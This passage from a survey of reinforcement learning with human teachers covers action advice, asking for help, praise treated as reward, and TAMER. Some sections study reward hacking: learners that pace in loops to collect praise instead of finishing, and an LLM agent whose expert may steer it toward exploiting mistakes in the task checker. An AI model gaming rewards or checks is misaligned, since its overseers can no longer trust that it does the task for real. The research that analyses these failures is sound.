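The only difference is the extra δ in front of the teacher's correction. To see how much it matters, suppose the policy is a single stored heading, so the gradient is 1, and α is 0.1. The learner proposes 10 degrees plus a random variation of 4 degrees, the teacher proposes 30 degrees, and k is 0.25, so the ship steers 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 30 = 26 degrees.

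Now suppose δ is −0.5. The 2002 update moves the learner's heading from 10 to 11.45 degrees, towards the teacher's, while the older update moves it to 9.2 degrees, away from the teacher's. If δ is zero, the older update leaves the heading at 10 degrees, and the 2002 update moves it to 11.5.

Early in training, δ is a poor guide to whether the teacher was right, because the critic's values are little more than guesses. If they are too optimistic, even an excellent action looks worse than expected. But the older update has an advantage when the critic is well trained and the teacher is mediocre, because the learner can then reject bad advice. Rosenstein and Barto accept that the older update may suit someone who trusts the critic more than the teacher. They also found that with their own update, the teacher's input could quickly undo progress the learner had made through practice.

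In their main test, a ship had to reach a goal as fast as possible through a current whose strength varied with position. The ship could change heading every 25 seconds, and the learner received −1 for every time step. The teacher was a simple program that always pointed the ship straight at the goal. Its route took 1,111 seconds, while the best possible route takes 536.6.

The experimenters set k by counting how often the ship had visited each region. k started at 0 everywhere and rose a little with each visit, so the learner gradually took control in familiar water. In regions the ship rarely visited, k slowly fell again and the teacher regained influence. This avoids the ambiguity of the Q-value spread, because a visit count measures familiarity regardless of how much the choice matters. But a learner may visit a place many times without learning to handle it.

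With the teacher's help, the ship reached the goal on its first attempt, which Rosenstein and Barto describe as virtually impossible with reinforcement learning alone. Over ten runs, its times improved quickly during the first 100 attempts and then slowly approached the optimum. They compared this with a learner that spent 1,000 attempts copying the teacher before it began to practise. The second learner performed much better at the start of its practice, but gradual sharing does better overall if the 1,000 slow voyages are counted. The better choice depends on whether the ship has useful work to do during training.

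Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller* (2004), repeated the experiment on a real robot arm with seven joints. The teacher was again a program, which moved the arm to its target in a straight line through the space of joint angles. The learner's aim was to use less effort, but it used more for the first 10 to 20 attempts because the actor began by proposing no movement, and blending this with the teacher's commands slowed the arm down while it was holding itself up against gravity. After 120 attempts, the arm used about 20% less effort than the teacher alone, averaged over five runs, although each movement took slightly longer (4.34 seconds against 4.16).

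Only one of these tests had a human teacher. In it, a simulated robot arm had to put a peg into one of several slots, and the teacher steered the gripper with a mouse. After five to ten attempts, the learner could propose movements, which the screen showed as short bars ahead of the gripper. If the bars pointed at the wrong slot, the teacher briefly steered the gripper towards the right one and the learner finished the task.

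The aim was to make the operator's work less tiring. Making the learner fully independent would have been a mistake, because only the operator knew which slot was the target. Rosenstein and Barto called the test preliminary, and its sensors and motors had none of the noise a real robot would have.

### A thousand pieces of advice

Torrey and Taylor calculated Clouse's spread from the teacher's Q-values instead of the learner's, which removes most of the ambiguity. The teacher has already mastered the task, so a small spread in its Q-values means that the choice hardly matters. The last column of the table shows a trained teacher's spreads in the corridor. If the teacher could give only one piece of advice, it would give it in cell 3.

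Torrey and Taylor used programs that had learned the task by reinforcement learning as teachers. They hoped such programs might one day teach people, for example to play a new computer game. This is partly why they chose action advice, which requires only that teacher and learner have the same actions available. Lin's taught lessons, by contrast, have to record each state in the form the learner uses. Because people also have limited patience, Torrey and Taylor let the teacher give advice only a fixed number of times.

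They tested four rules for spending this budget:

- *Early advising*: advise in every state until the budget runs out.
- *Importance advising*: advise only when the teacher's spread reaches a threshold.
- *Mistake correcting*: have the learner announce its next action, and advise only if the state is important and the action differs from the teacher's choice.
- *Predictive advising*: do the same, but predict the learner's next action instead of having it announced. After each episode, the teacher fits a new predictor to what the learner did.

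The main test was Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze while being chased by four ghosts. A few large pellets let the player eat the ghosts for a short time, and each ghost eaten earns many points. The learners practised for up to 1,000 games but could receive only 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in a single well-played game. Learners that used 16 simple features to describe the game eventually averaged about 2,600 points, and those that used seven carefully engineered features averaged about 3,800, compared with 250 for random play.

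When teacher and learner used the same features and learning algorithm, mistake correcting performed best, followed by predictive advising, importance advising and early advising. With the 16 features, all four rules beat practice without advice, and mistake correcting and predictive advising were statistically tied. With the seven features, early advising was no better than no advice. The comparison somewhat favors the three rules other than early advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best.

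How well predictive advising ranked depended on how accurately the teacher could predict the learner's move. In the pairings above, the teacher was right 79% and 86% of the time. When a seven-feature teacher advised a 16-feature learner, its accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, accuracy was around 50%, and predictive advising was usually no better than early advising.

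Weak teachers could still help strong learners. A 16-feature teacher that averaged 2,600 points helped seven-feature learners learn faster, and they then overtook it. This worked only with mistake correcting and predictive advising, and the advice had to come early, before the learner became the better player. None of the mismatched teachers did measurable harm.

A learner's starting estimates of action values affect how much it gains from advice. If they are too high, every untried action looks promising, so after following a piece of advice once, the learner tries the alternatives and takes a while to repeat the advised action. Torrey and Taylor therefore started all their learners with low estimates, even though high ones can help a learner explore without a teacher.

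Another problem with using the teacher's Q-values is that they are correct only if the learner goes on to behave like the teacher, as Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*. For example, the teacher's Q-values favor going right in cell 1, but both moves there are worth nothing to the corridor learner that always turns back in cell 2. Advising this learner in cell 1 doesn't help until someone corrects it in cell 2.

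This kind of mismatch can also make advice harmful. A teacher that plans far ahead may recommend a move that helps only if the player carries out the rest of the plan. Fachantidis and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for people playing fast games, who tend to concentrate on surviving the next few seconds. They prefer a teacher whose advice is good on average, whatever the player does next. They also replaced the fixed rules with a teacher that learns when to advise, treating "say nothing" as one of its actions. Their method doesn't require the learner to announce its moves, which would be too much to expect of a person in the middle of a game.

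### Who should start the exchange

Under all four of Torrey and Taylor's rules, the teacher watches every move until the budget runs out. A program can do this easily, but for a person, watching may be more work than advising. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how many states the teacher had to look at, as well as how well the learner played. They used the same Pac-Man game and the same seven features. In the main experiments, the learner practised alone for 100 games before any teaching began.

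They first compared rules that leave the decision to the teacher with three that leave it to the learner. The learner could ask when its own spread was small (as in Clouse's method), when it was large, or when the state was unlike any it had seen. Mistake correcting, which the teacher controls, was clearly the best. After 200 games with the teacher, its learners averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best rule. The learner's three rules did not differ significantly from one another, though all beat practice without advice.

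But mistake correcting required the teacher to look at 72,382 states, while the learner's rules required at most 6,359. If a person needed one second to judge each state, mistake correcting would take about 20 hours, and any of the learner's rules would take less than two.

Amir and colleagues then split the decision about when to give advice between the learner and the teacher. The learner calls the teacher, who looks at the state and gives advice only if the state is important and the learner is about to make a mistake. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help. In the best version, the learner called when its own spread was large. This version matched the scores of mistake correcting and reduced the number of states the teacher looked at to 64,711.

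That saves about 11%, which would leave our imaginary teacher with 18 hours of watching. The teaching also lasted longer, 140 games instead of 90. This may not matter for a driver who is in the car anyway, but it could cancel out the benefit for an expert who has to come to a laboratory. The saving was much larger when the learner had first practised alone for 300 games, because it was then better at recognising the states that mattered.

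Calling the teacher when the learner's spread was *small* did worse than calling at random half the time. This result is weaker evidence against Clouse's measure than it looks, because it depends on how the teacher responds. In many states with a small spread, no move would do much damage, so the teacher judged them unimportant and gave no advice. Most of the budget therefore went unused for a long time. When the teacher gave advice without first judging the state's importance, asking on a small spread worked about as well as asking on a large one.

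Rules based on importance also have an advantage in Pac-Man because one wrong turn can end the game. Amir and colleagues expect such rules to do less well in tasks where the learner can reverse its mistakes, such as mapping unknown territory. They think it would be better for the learner in those tasks to ask when it is uncertain or the situation is unfamiliar.

In another test, the learner first practised in a version of the game without the large pellets. By the time the pellets were added, it had settled on a policy that ignored them. Practice alone did not teach it to use them, but with advice it improved quickly. Like the corridor learner that found the small exit first, it could not tell that a better policy existed. Asking for advice in unfamiliar states was relatively more useful here, probably because the states near the pellets looked new.

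Amir and colleagues' teacher was also a program. It judged every state by the same standard and answered at once, however often the learner called. A person might miss a call, or take several seconds to understand what was happening in the game, and a ghost may have caught the player by then. The experiments measure how much attention each rule requires, but not how well a person could provide that attention.

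### Learning when to ask

All the rules so far for when the learner should ask require an engineer to choose a measure and a threshold. Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, instead makes asking an additional action with a fixed penalty, so the learner can learn when to ask in the same way it learns when to take any other action.

A penalty for asking makes the learner consider both how likely it is to be wrong and how much reward a mistake would lose. Suppose each question in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.05, and the learner will act perfectly after the current move. If it doesn't know which way to go, guessing loses half the spread on average, which is about 0.036 in cell 0 and 0.095 in cell 3, so it should guess in cell 0 and ask in cell 3. If it is 95% sure in cell 3, the expected loss is less than 0.01 and it should act without asking. With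 this penalty, the fully trained learner that kept asking in cell 0 would stop asking there.

A beginner doesn't know any of these numbers. When all its estimates are zero, asking looks like a pure loss, so it has to ask a few times to find out how much the answers help.

A learner can also be wrong without any internal sign of it. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin always sits at the far right during training, so learners often learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, asking for help improves their performance. But requests triggered by signals from inside the learner's network tend to come only after it has made a mistake. The network doesn't appear to represent the coin at all, so the learner shows no uncertainty before missing it.

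Developers have recently begun to apply the same idea to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, a project page from 2025 or 2026, describes training such an agent with reinforcement learning and giving it a tool for consulting an expert. The expert is a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the learner may consult it at most three times per task. The expert returns a complete plan, with the exact tools to call and the values to enter, rather than just the next action.

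Unlike most human teachers, this expert has already analysed the program that checks whether the task is complete. Its advice is therefore likely to be very accurate, but it may also steer the learner towards behaviour that the program accepts by mistake. At the first step of training, 88% of the learner's attempts failed because its tool calls were not in the required format. Consulting the expert also requires a tool call, so a learner that cannot format tool calls correctly has no way to ask the expert how to do it.

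## Human feedback treated as reward

A reinforcement learner can learn from praise and blame without a new algorithm. A program can turn each button press into a number, such as +1 or −1, and pass it to the learner as reward, either added to the environment's reward or in place of it.

Treating feedback as reward is an older idea than the field of reinforcement learning. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a machine that filled gaps in its instructions with random choices. A pain signal cancelled the recent choices and a pleasure signal made them permanent. In 1973, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra named this kind of training "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher who supplies the right answers. In their blackjack program, the critic was the result of the game. The program treated all its decisions in a winning game as right and all those in a losing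 game as wrong. Using a person as the critic caused problems that did not arise in either scheme.

### Cobot and the virtual kitchen

In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) tested human feedback as reward in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat as characters. Their program, Cobot, was already popular there for its statistics on who talked to whom. From May 2000, it also acted on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, which included proposing a topic, starting a word game, introducing two users to each other and staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment. Cobot applied all feedback to its most recent action.

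Users wanted different things, so Cobot learned a separate set of values for each of them and combined the sets for whoever was in the room. This kept a few enthusiasts from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else. It also made learning faster, since a single set of values would have had to account for which of about 250 people were present.

In five months, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about 12 each, though a handful of users gave far more. When a user clearly preferred some actions to others, Cobot learned those preferences, and it behaved noticeably differently when its most dedicated trainers were in the room. But average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was a poor measure here because users grew bored with things they had once rewarded. Satisfied users also tended to stop giving feedback, and a learner that counts silence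 as zero reward can't distinguish them from indifferent users.

In studies from 2006 and 2008, Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, and its reward at each step was the sum of the teacher's numerical feedback and the environment's reward, as Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

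Many teachers used the reward to guide what the robot did next. They might reward an object the robot had not yet touched, hoping it would pick the object up. Q-learning applies a reward to the action just taken, so these rewards reinforced the robot's previous action instead. Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate guidance channel that let the teacher point out an object for the robot to use next. With this channel, the robot learned the task in roughly half as many actions and failed less often.

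The teachers also praised more than they blamed. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that 16 of the 18 people in one kitchen study did so even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was generally at its worst. Over the whole study, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. They also found that, of 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than blame and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris learners could not clear even ten lines a game, but their teachers still mostly praised them.

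### Praise that keeps the learner from finishing

Generous praise can stop a learner from ever reaching its goal. If a teacher in the corridor gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, with no other reward and gamma at 0.9, a learner in cell 3 earns 1 by finishing. If it instead steps back to cell 2 and paces between the two cells forever, it earns −0.5, 1, −0.5, 1 and so on, for a discounted return of (−0.5 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.11. Because this is more than 1, the learner paces instead of finishing.

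The engineer's bonus for entering cell 2 had the same effect, but that reward was badly designed, whereas this teacher has judged every move correctly. Restoring the environment's reward of 1 in cell 4 doesn't help either, because finishing is then worth 2, still less than 2.11.

The teacher could break the loop by penalizing each left step by more than 0.71. To calculate that number, the teacher would have to know gamma and add up the judgements over whole round trips. Engineers can use a formula called potential-based shaping to make extra rewards cancel out over a round trip, but people pressing buttons don't follow it.

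The learner's designer has other options, as the table shows for the original judgements of +1 and −0.5.

| Gamma | What happens at cell 4 | Worth of going right from cell 3 | Worth of stepping back and pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | The episode ends | 1 | 24.6 |
| 0.9 | The episode ends | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.75 | The episode ends | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0 | The episode ends | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | The learner returns to cell 0 and carries on | 10 | 2.11 |

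With gamma at 0, the learner considers only the next judgement, so it goes right and finishes. In the last row, gamma is still 0.9 but the episode never ends. Reaching cell 4 no longer stops the praise, and going right forever earns 1 at every step.

### Discounting and the end of the episode

Knox and Stone call such loops *positive circuits*. They were the first to point out that nearly all earlier projects had used a low gamma, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen robot, while researchers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. The low values fit the corridor example, where pacing stops being worthwhile once gamma falls below about 0.82.

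To test the explanation, Knox and Stone first used the judgements of the 19 people who had trained learners in Mountain Car. They fitted a model to each person's judgements and gave its predictions to a new learner as reward. With gamma at 1, all 19 learners got the worst possible score, reaching the 400-step limit without getting up the hill. With gamma at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per episode with gamma at 1 than with gamma at 0, so they were failing at the task because they maximised the reward they had been given.

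The 19 people had originally taught short-sighted learners, though, and might have judged differently if they had seen a far-sighted one going in circles. In the next experiment, people therefore trained learners live, with gamma set at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The task was a 30-cell maze whose shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone recruited the teachers online and gave them one key for reward and one for punishment. The teachers could train the learner however they liked, and 42 provided usable data.

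The learner reached the goal less often as gamma increased. The difference between gammas of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), even though these groups had only ten and seven people. Knox and Stone also searched the reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42. Half of the teachers who mostly punished had still created one.

Some teachers seem to have adapted. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one teacher in the 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key. This doesn't prove that they understood the problem, since a learner that goes in circles also gives its teacher more to punish. But constant punishment does work in this maze, because the quickest way for the learner to end it is to reach the goal. It would fail in a maze with a nearby pit that also ends the episode, because the learner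 would head for the pit.

Removing the end of the episode worked much better. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 people and a maze in which reaching the goal returned the learner to the start, as in the last row of the table. Success was now about the same at every gamma below 1. Teachers also no longer had to limit their praise. At gammas of 0.9 and below, learners tended to do better when praise made up a larger share of their feedback.

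A short-sighted learner may do just as well on the task it was trained on, but far-sighted learners had an advantage when Knox and Stone changed the maze after training. They blocked the best route two cells below the goal and tested the learners that had mastered the original task. Nine of the 19 trained with gamma at 0.99 found another way, while none of those trained at 0 or 0.7 did. A short-sighted learner learns only which moves its teacher liked, but a far-sighted one can sometimes work out from the same key presses where the teacher wanted it to go. That could eventually let it find a better route than the teacher had in mind.

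This success depended on the maze being small. Between moves, the learner recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times, which would be impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone tried a method that concentrates on states near the learner, as most practical algorithms do, the learner took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, instead of 93. They suspect that the bias towards praise is again the cause. Praise raises the estimated value of places the learner has visited, while the estimates for unvisited places are still zero, so the learner stays close to where it has been.

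A final experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. The far-sighted learner again did best when neither the pit nor the goal ended the episode. When both ended it, the method that concentrates on nearby states succeeded more often than the thorough method, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. For practical applications, Knox and Stone recommended learners that consider only immediate feedback. TAMER, which they had developed earlier, does this by choosing the action for which it predicts the most praise.

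### Praise as a message

The loops come from treating praise as reward to collect, which the teacher may never have meant it to be. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two ideas of what a teacher expects from a learner. The learner might try to collect as much reward as possible, or it might take each reward as a message that the action was correct.

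A learner can also be built to treat feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind. In the corridor there are 16 possible policies, because the learner can go left or right in each of four cells. It starts by considering all 16 equally likely. If the teacher praises a right step in cell 3, the eight policies that go right there become more likely and the other eight less likely. Praise for a right step in each of the four cells makes going right everywhere the most likely policy. The learner has no reason to pace back and forth, because that would only produce more feedback about moves it already understands.

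To find out which learner people have in mind, Ho and colleagues designed a task in which a teacher who only marks moves as right or wrong creates a loop. A virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles has to follow a path from the bottom left corner, up two tiles and right two, to a house in the top right corner. It must stay out of the garden, which covers the other four tiles. If the teacher rewards steps along the path generously enough, the dog can gain reward overall by repeatedly walking most of the way to the house and cutting back through the garden to the start.

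In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs make one move apiece and responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their responses to the six-step loop through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. They are very unlikely to have assumed that dogs don't add up rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), which gives a fuller account of the data, reports that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

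The message hypothesis didn't explain every teacher's feedback. When Ho and colleagues grouped similar teachers together, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which Ho and colleagues hadn't expected. These teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the direction, or assumed that it would recognise path tiles as a type. With this feedback, a reward-maximising dog could walk up and down the path without ever being punished.

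The results were almost identical when 80 more people used either a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) or a purely verbal one. With the physical scale, 36 of 40 people created a profitable loop, compared with 35 of 40 with the verbal one. So the words mixed in with physical rewards on the original scale, which are obviously messages, don't seem to explain the earlier result.

A more serious objection is that nobody in these experiments taught the same dog twice. A teacher might be generous at first and cut the rewards once the dog has learned. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script whatever they did, improving until it performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walking the loop on day eight. It still earned an average of +0.67 for the loop. But in a longer version with 41 people, where the loop came after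 seven perfect days, the average was only +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

People reduce their praise as the learner improves, which a fixed code of "right" and "wrong" doesn't predict. COACH, a later method, assumes that feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves. Ho and colleagues point out that the teachers still rewarded the steps along the path, and that someone who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made it yield no net reward. Still, this is the weakest part of their evidence against the payment hypothesis.

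The strongest evidence comes from learners that actually responded to feedback. In three versions of a third experiment, each with 180 people, every teacher trained one of six learning programs for ten simulated days. Four programs maximised reward and two treated it as a message. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the two that treated reward as a message to the house, while the others often stayed on the path collecting praise. The teachers of those other programs could see this but did not cut rewards any more than the rest did. In one version, they even gave more to the programs that were best at planning ahead. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

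In simulations, a teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and punished going backwards or into the garden, successfully trained all six programs, so the task was not the problem. People didn't teach that way. However, they had at most 100 moves to discover what kind of learner they were teaching, and the teachers in Knox and Stone's maze may have begun to adapt to theirs. The experiments don't show what people would do after weeks with the same robot.

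Every experiment also used the same nine-tile layout, which Ho and colleagues chose because the two hypotheses make different predictions there. With a single action, such as pressing a lever, feedback given as a reward would look the same as feedback given as a message. The learners had no desires of their own, whereas a real dog may enjoy the flower bed. No real dog or child took part, so the experiments show how people teach but not how dogs or children understand the teaching. There is some evidence about how people expect others to understand punishment. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that clearly communicates disapproval without making the offender worse off to work as well as one that does make the offender worse off.

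## Predicting the teacher's judgement: TAMER

People got the virtual dog to its house far more often when it treated praise as information than when it treated praise as a reward to maximize. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008 and described at length in 2009, also treats feedback as information. Each button press labels what the learner has just done, much as a driver's steering direction labelled one of ALVINN's camera images. The learner uses these labels to fit a function that predicts how the teacher would judge any action in any state. It then takes the action it predicts the teacher would rate highest.

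### One label at a time

Call the teacher's judgement h and the learner's prediction of it Ĥ(s, a). If each step lasts several seconds, a press clearly refers to the latest step, and the simplest version of the update is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning update without the term for the value of the next state. Knox and Stone left out future feedback because they assume that the teacher already considers an action's later consequences when judging it. Someone might praise a move to the right in cell 0 of the corridor, for example, because the goal lies in that direction. If the learner also added up the praise it expected later, it would count the same consequences twice, and it might start pacing back and forth to collect more praise.

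Suppose all predictions start at zero, α is 0.5, and the teacher gives +1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. One judgement in each cell is then enough to teach the whole policy. Praise for moving right raises the prediction for right to 0.5, and blame for moving left lowers the prediction for left to −0.5, so in either case right has the higher prediction.

The predictions only have to rank the actions correctly, even if the values themselves are inaccurate. If the teacher would always give +1 for moving right in cell 2 but the learner predicts only 0.5, the learner still moves right as long as its prediction for left is lower.

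When the teacher is silent, TAMER makes no update, because the teacher may be distracted, or may be satisfied and have left. If the learner instead counted silence as a judgement of zero, three correct moves without comment would reduce its prediction from 0.5 to 0.0625, and it would forget what a satisfied teacher had taught it. The drawback is that silence has no effect even when the teacher uses it to mean "not good enough".

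The learner always takes the action it predicts the teacher will rate highest, and the teacher's criticism makes it explore. Each time the teacher punishes an action, the predicted rating for that action drops, until another action has a higher one and the learner tries that instead. This works only if the teacher recognises that a better action exists. If a robot takes the second-fastest route and its teacher praises it, the robot may never try the fastest. Knox and Stone recommend some other way of exploring for tasks in which the teacher doesn't know about all the good actions.

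### Which step the teacher meant

In Mountain Car, the learner acts about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time the teacher has pressed a button, the move in question is several steps old. TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent steps according to how likely each one is to be the one the teacher was judging. If f is the probability distribution of the teacher's delay, a step that began b seconds ago and ended e seconds ago gets

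c = ∫ f(x) dx, from e to b

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds, and that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credit is assigned as follows.

| Step | When it happened | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s ago | None | 0 |
| Second-latest | 0.15–0.3 s ago | 0.1 s | 0.25 |
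| Third-latest | 0.3–0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth-latest | 0.45–0.6 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The learner weights its predictions for the four steps by their credit, adds them up and compares the total with the teacher's judgement. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to that step's credit. If all four predictions start at zero, α is 0.5 and the teacher gives +1, the predictions become 0, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

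Some of this credit goes to the wrong steps, since the teacher probably had only one of them in mind. But a bad move that shares the praise for a good one will appear next to other moves later, so the errors should partly cancel out over many presses.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris, and 19 trained them in Mountain Car. In each group, at least a quarter could not program. The teachers pressed one key for praise and another for blame, and nobody told them how the learner worked.

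In Tetris, an action was the final position of a falling piece. The learner placed less than one piece a second, so each press could refer to a single placement. After two practice runs, the teachers' learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The fastest starter among the self-taught programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. But programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually did far better. Two of them learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but one later reached about 586,000 lines after 3,000 games and the other about 349,000 after 5,000.

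Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further. The learner may have limited them, because it could predict their judgements only with a weighted sum of board features. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) used a more detailed description of the board and let people train for up to a week. With the standard interface, 16 teachers produced learners that averaged 926.5 lines. This shows that 66 lines was not the limit of what people can teach, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which change mattered most.

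Li and colleagues also found that teachers respond to what the screen shows them. Nineteen teachers saw a graph of the learner's uncertainty, which fell when they gave feedback. They gave almost five times as much feedback as the standard group, but their learners cleared only 645 lines on average. Another 16 teachers saw a graph of lines cleared, and their learners averaged 1,242. The differences in score could be due to chance, but those in the amount of feedback probably were not. Li and colleagues suspect that the teachers who saw the uncertainty graph were giving feedback to bring it down.

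In Mountain Car, each person trained three TAMER learners for 20 episodes each, the first for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action it actually takes next. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over three episodes and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER learners did better than the three-episode version throughout. They did better than the 20-episode version for about the first five episodes, after which the two were similar.

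Results varied widely between teachers. Learners with the best five teachers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, which makes the gap look larger than if they had predicted who would teach well. Technical training didn't explain the differences, because the four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

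In both tasks, the learner never saw the score, but the experimenters told the teachers what it was and asked them to maximise it. The experiments therefore show that people can teach a goal through praise and blame when someone has given them an exact one. They are weaker evidence that people can teach a behaviour they themselves prefer, which was one of the benefits Knox and Stone hoped for.

### Adding a coded reward

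If a good reward function exists, a learner that ignores it wastes information. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe human feedback as "rich yet flawed" and coded reward as "poor yet flawless". They tried eight methods of using models of two Mountain Car teachers, one typical and one the best of the 19, to help Sarsa(λ) over 500 episodes. The table shows how each method affected the total reward.

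| What the learner did with the predicted feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Added it to the Q-values, but only when choosing an action (*action biasing*) | Best with both models |
| Let TAMER choose the action some of the time (*control sharing*) | Second best |
| Added it to the reward (*reward shaping*) | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Added it to the Q-values for choosing and for learning (*Q augmentation*) | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone |
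| Used it to set the starting Q-values | Small gain at best |
| Turned it into a value for each state and rewarded increases in that value | Very little effect |
| Treated TAMER's choice as an extra action | Helped with the best teacher's model, hurt with the typical one |
| Used it as an extra input for estimating Q-values | Worse than Sarsa(λ) alone |

With the typical teacher's model, several of these methods did better than either TAMER or Sarsa(λ) alone. Most of the successful ones were still ahead when Sarsa(λ) had 1,000 episodes instead of 500, so the benefit of the teacher's model was not only faster learning.

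The gains depended on low starting Q-values, as they did in the Pac-Man experiments with action advice. Each step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so zero is a high starting estimate. Almost all the methods worked better when Knox and Stone started the Q-values at about −120, roughly the return of a decent run.

Knox and Stone (2012) returned to the four best methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. They added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, and tried a range of weights for the teacher's model. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and neither was clearly better than the other. Reward shaping, the method researchers most often suggested, made no significant difference to pole balancing even at its best weight.

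Methods worked better the more directly they influenced the learner's choices, and worse the more they interfered with its Q-values. To see why, suppose that in the corridor a confused teacher's model predicts +1 for going left in cell 2 and −1 for going right. With action biasing, the learner often goes the wrong way at first, but the bad advice stays out of its Q-values, as it did with Whitehead's critic. With some exploration, the Q-values will eventually favour right by 0.171. If the weight on the teacher's predictions starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per episode, as in the experiments, the learner will choose correctly after about 122 episodes. With reward shaping, the bad praise gets into the Q-values, so the learner also has to unlearn it.

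All this assumed that the teacher had finished before the learner began to practise with the reward. To let teachers step in later, Knox and Stone made the teacher's influence grow in states similar to those where the teacher had recently been training the learner, and fade elsewhere. All the test conditions did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, but the only teacher was one of the researchers, and each condition had three runs, too few for statistical significance.

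### Learning from the screen

In early versions of TAMER, an engineer had to choose the features that described each state. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of these features with a neural network so that the learner could work from the images on the screen. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a bowler, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

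A network of this kind would normally need far more labels than a person can give, so Warnell and colleagues reduced what it had to learn from the teacher. Before the teacher gave any feedback, they used images from random play to train part of the network to compress two successive screens from 51,200 numbers to 100 numbers. The feedback then had to train only the small remaining part. The learner also stored every judgement and reused it many times, much as Lin's learner replayed its lessons.

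Nine people each played two games themselves, practised teaching for ten minutes and then trained a new learner for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 judgements. Six of the nine learners ended up playing better than their teachers, and the other three played about as well. On average, the learners overtook their teachers after seven minutes and a professional games tester after 15. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their learners did not learn a useful policy.

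At the time, this was much better than reinforcement learning could do without a teacher. Several deep-learning programs had trained for days and scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270. However, Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which was an unusually favourable choice. It has just four actions, and even a person who bowls badly can easily tell a good throw from a bad one.

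### Waiting for the pins to fall

TAMER relies on teachers to judge an action's long-term effects as soon as they see it. Warnell and colleagues noticed that in Bowling, people tended instead to wait until they could count the fallen pins, two to four seconds after the throw or curve that mattered. Their feedback was therefore based on the result, as an ordinary reward function is.

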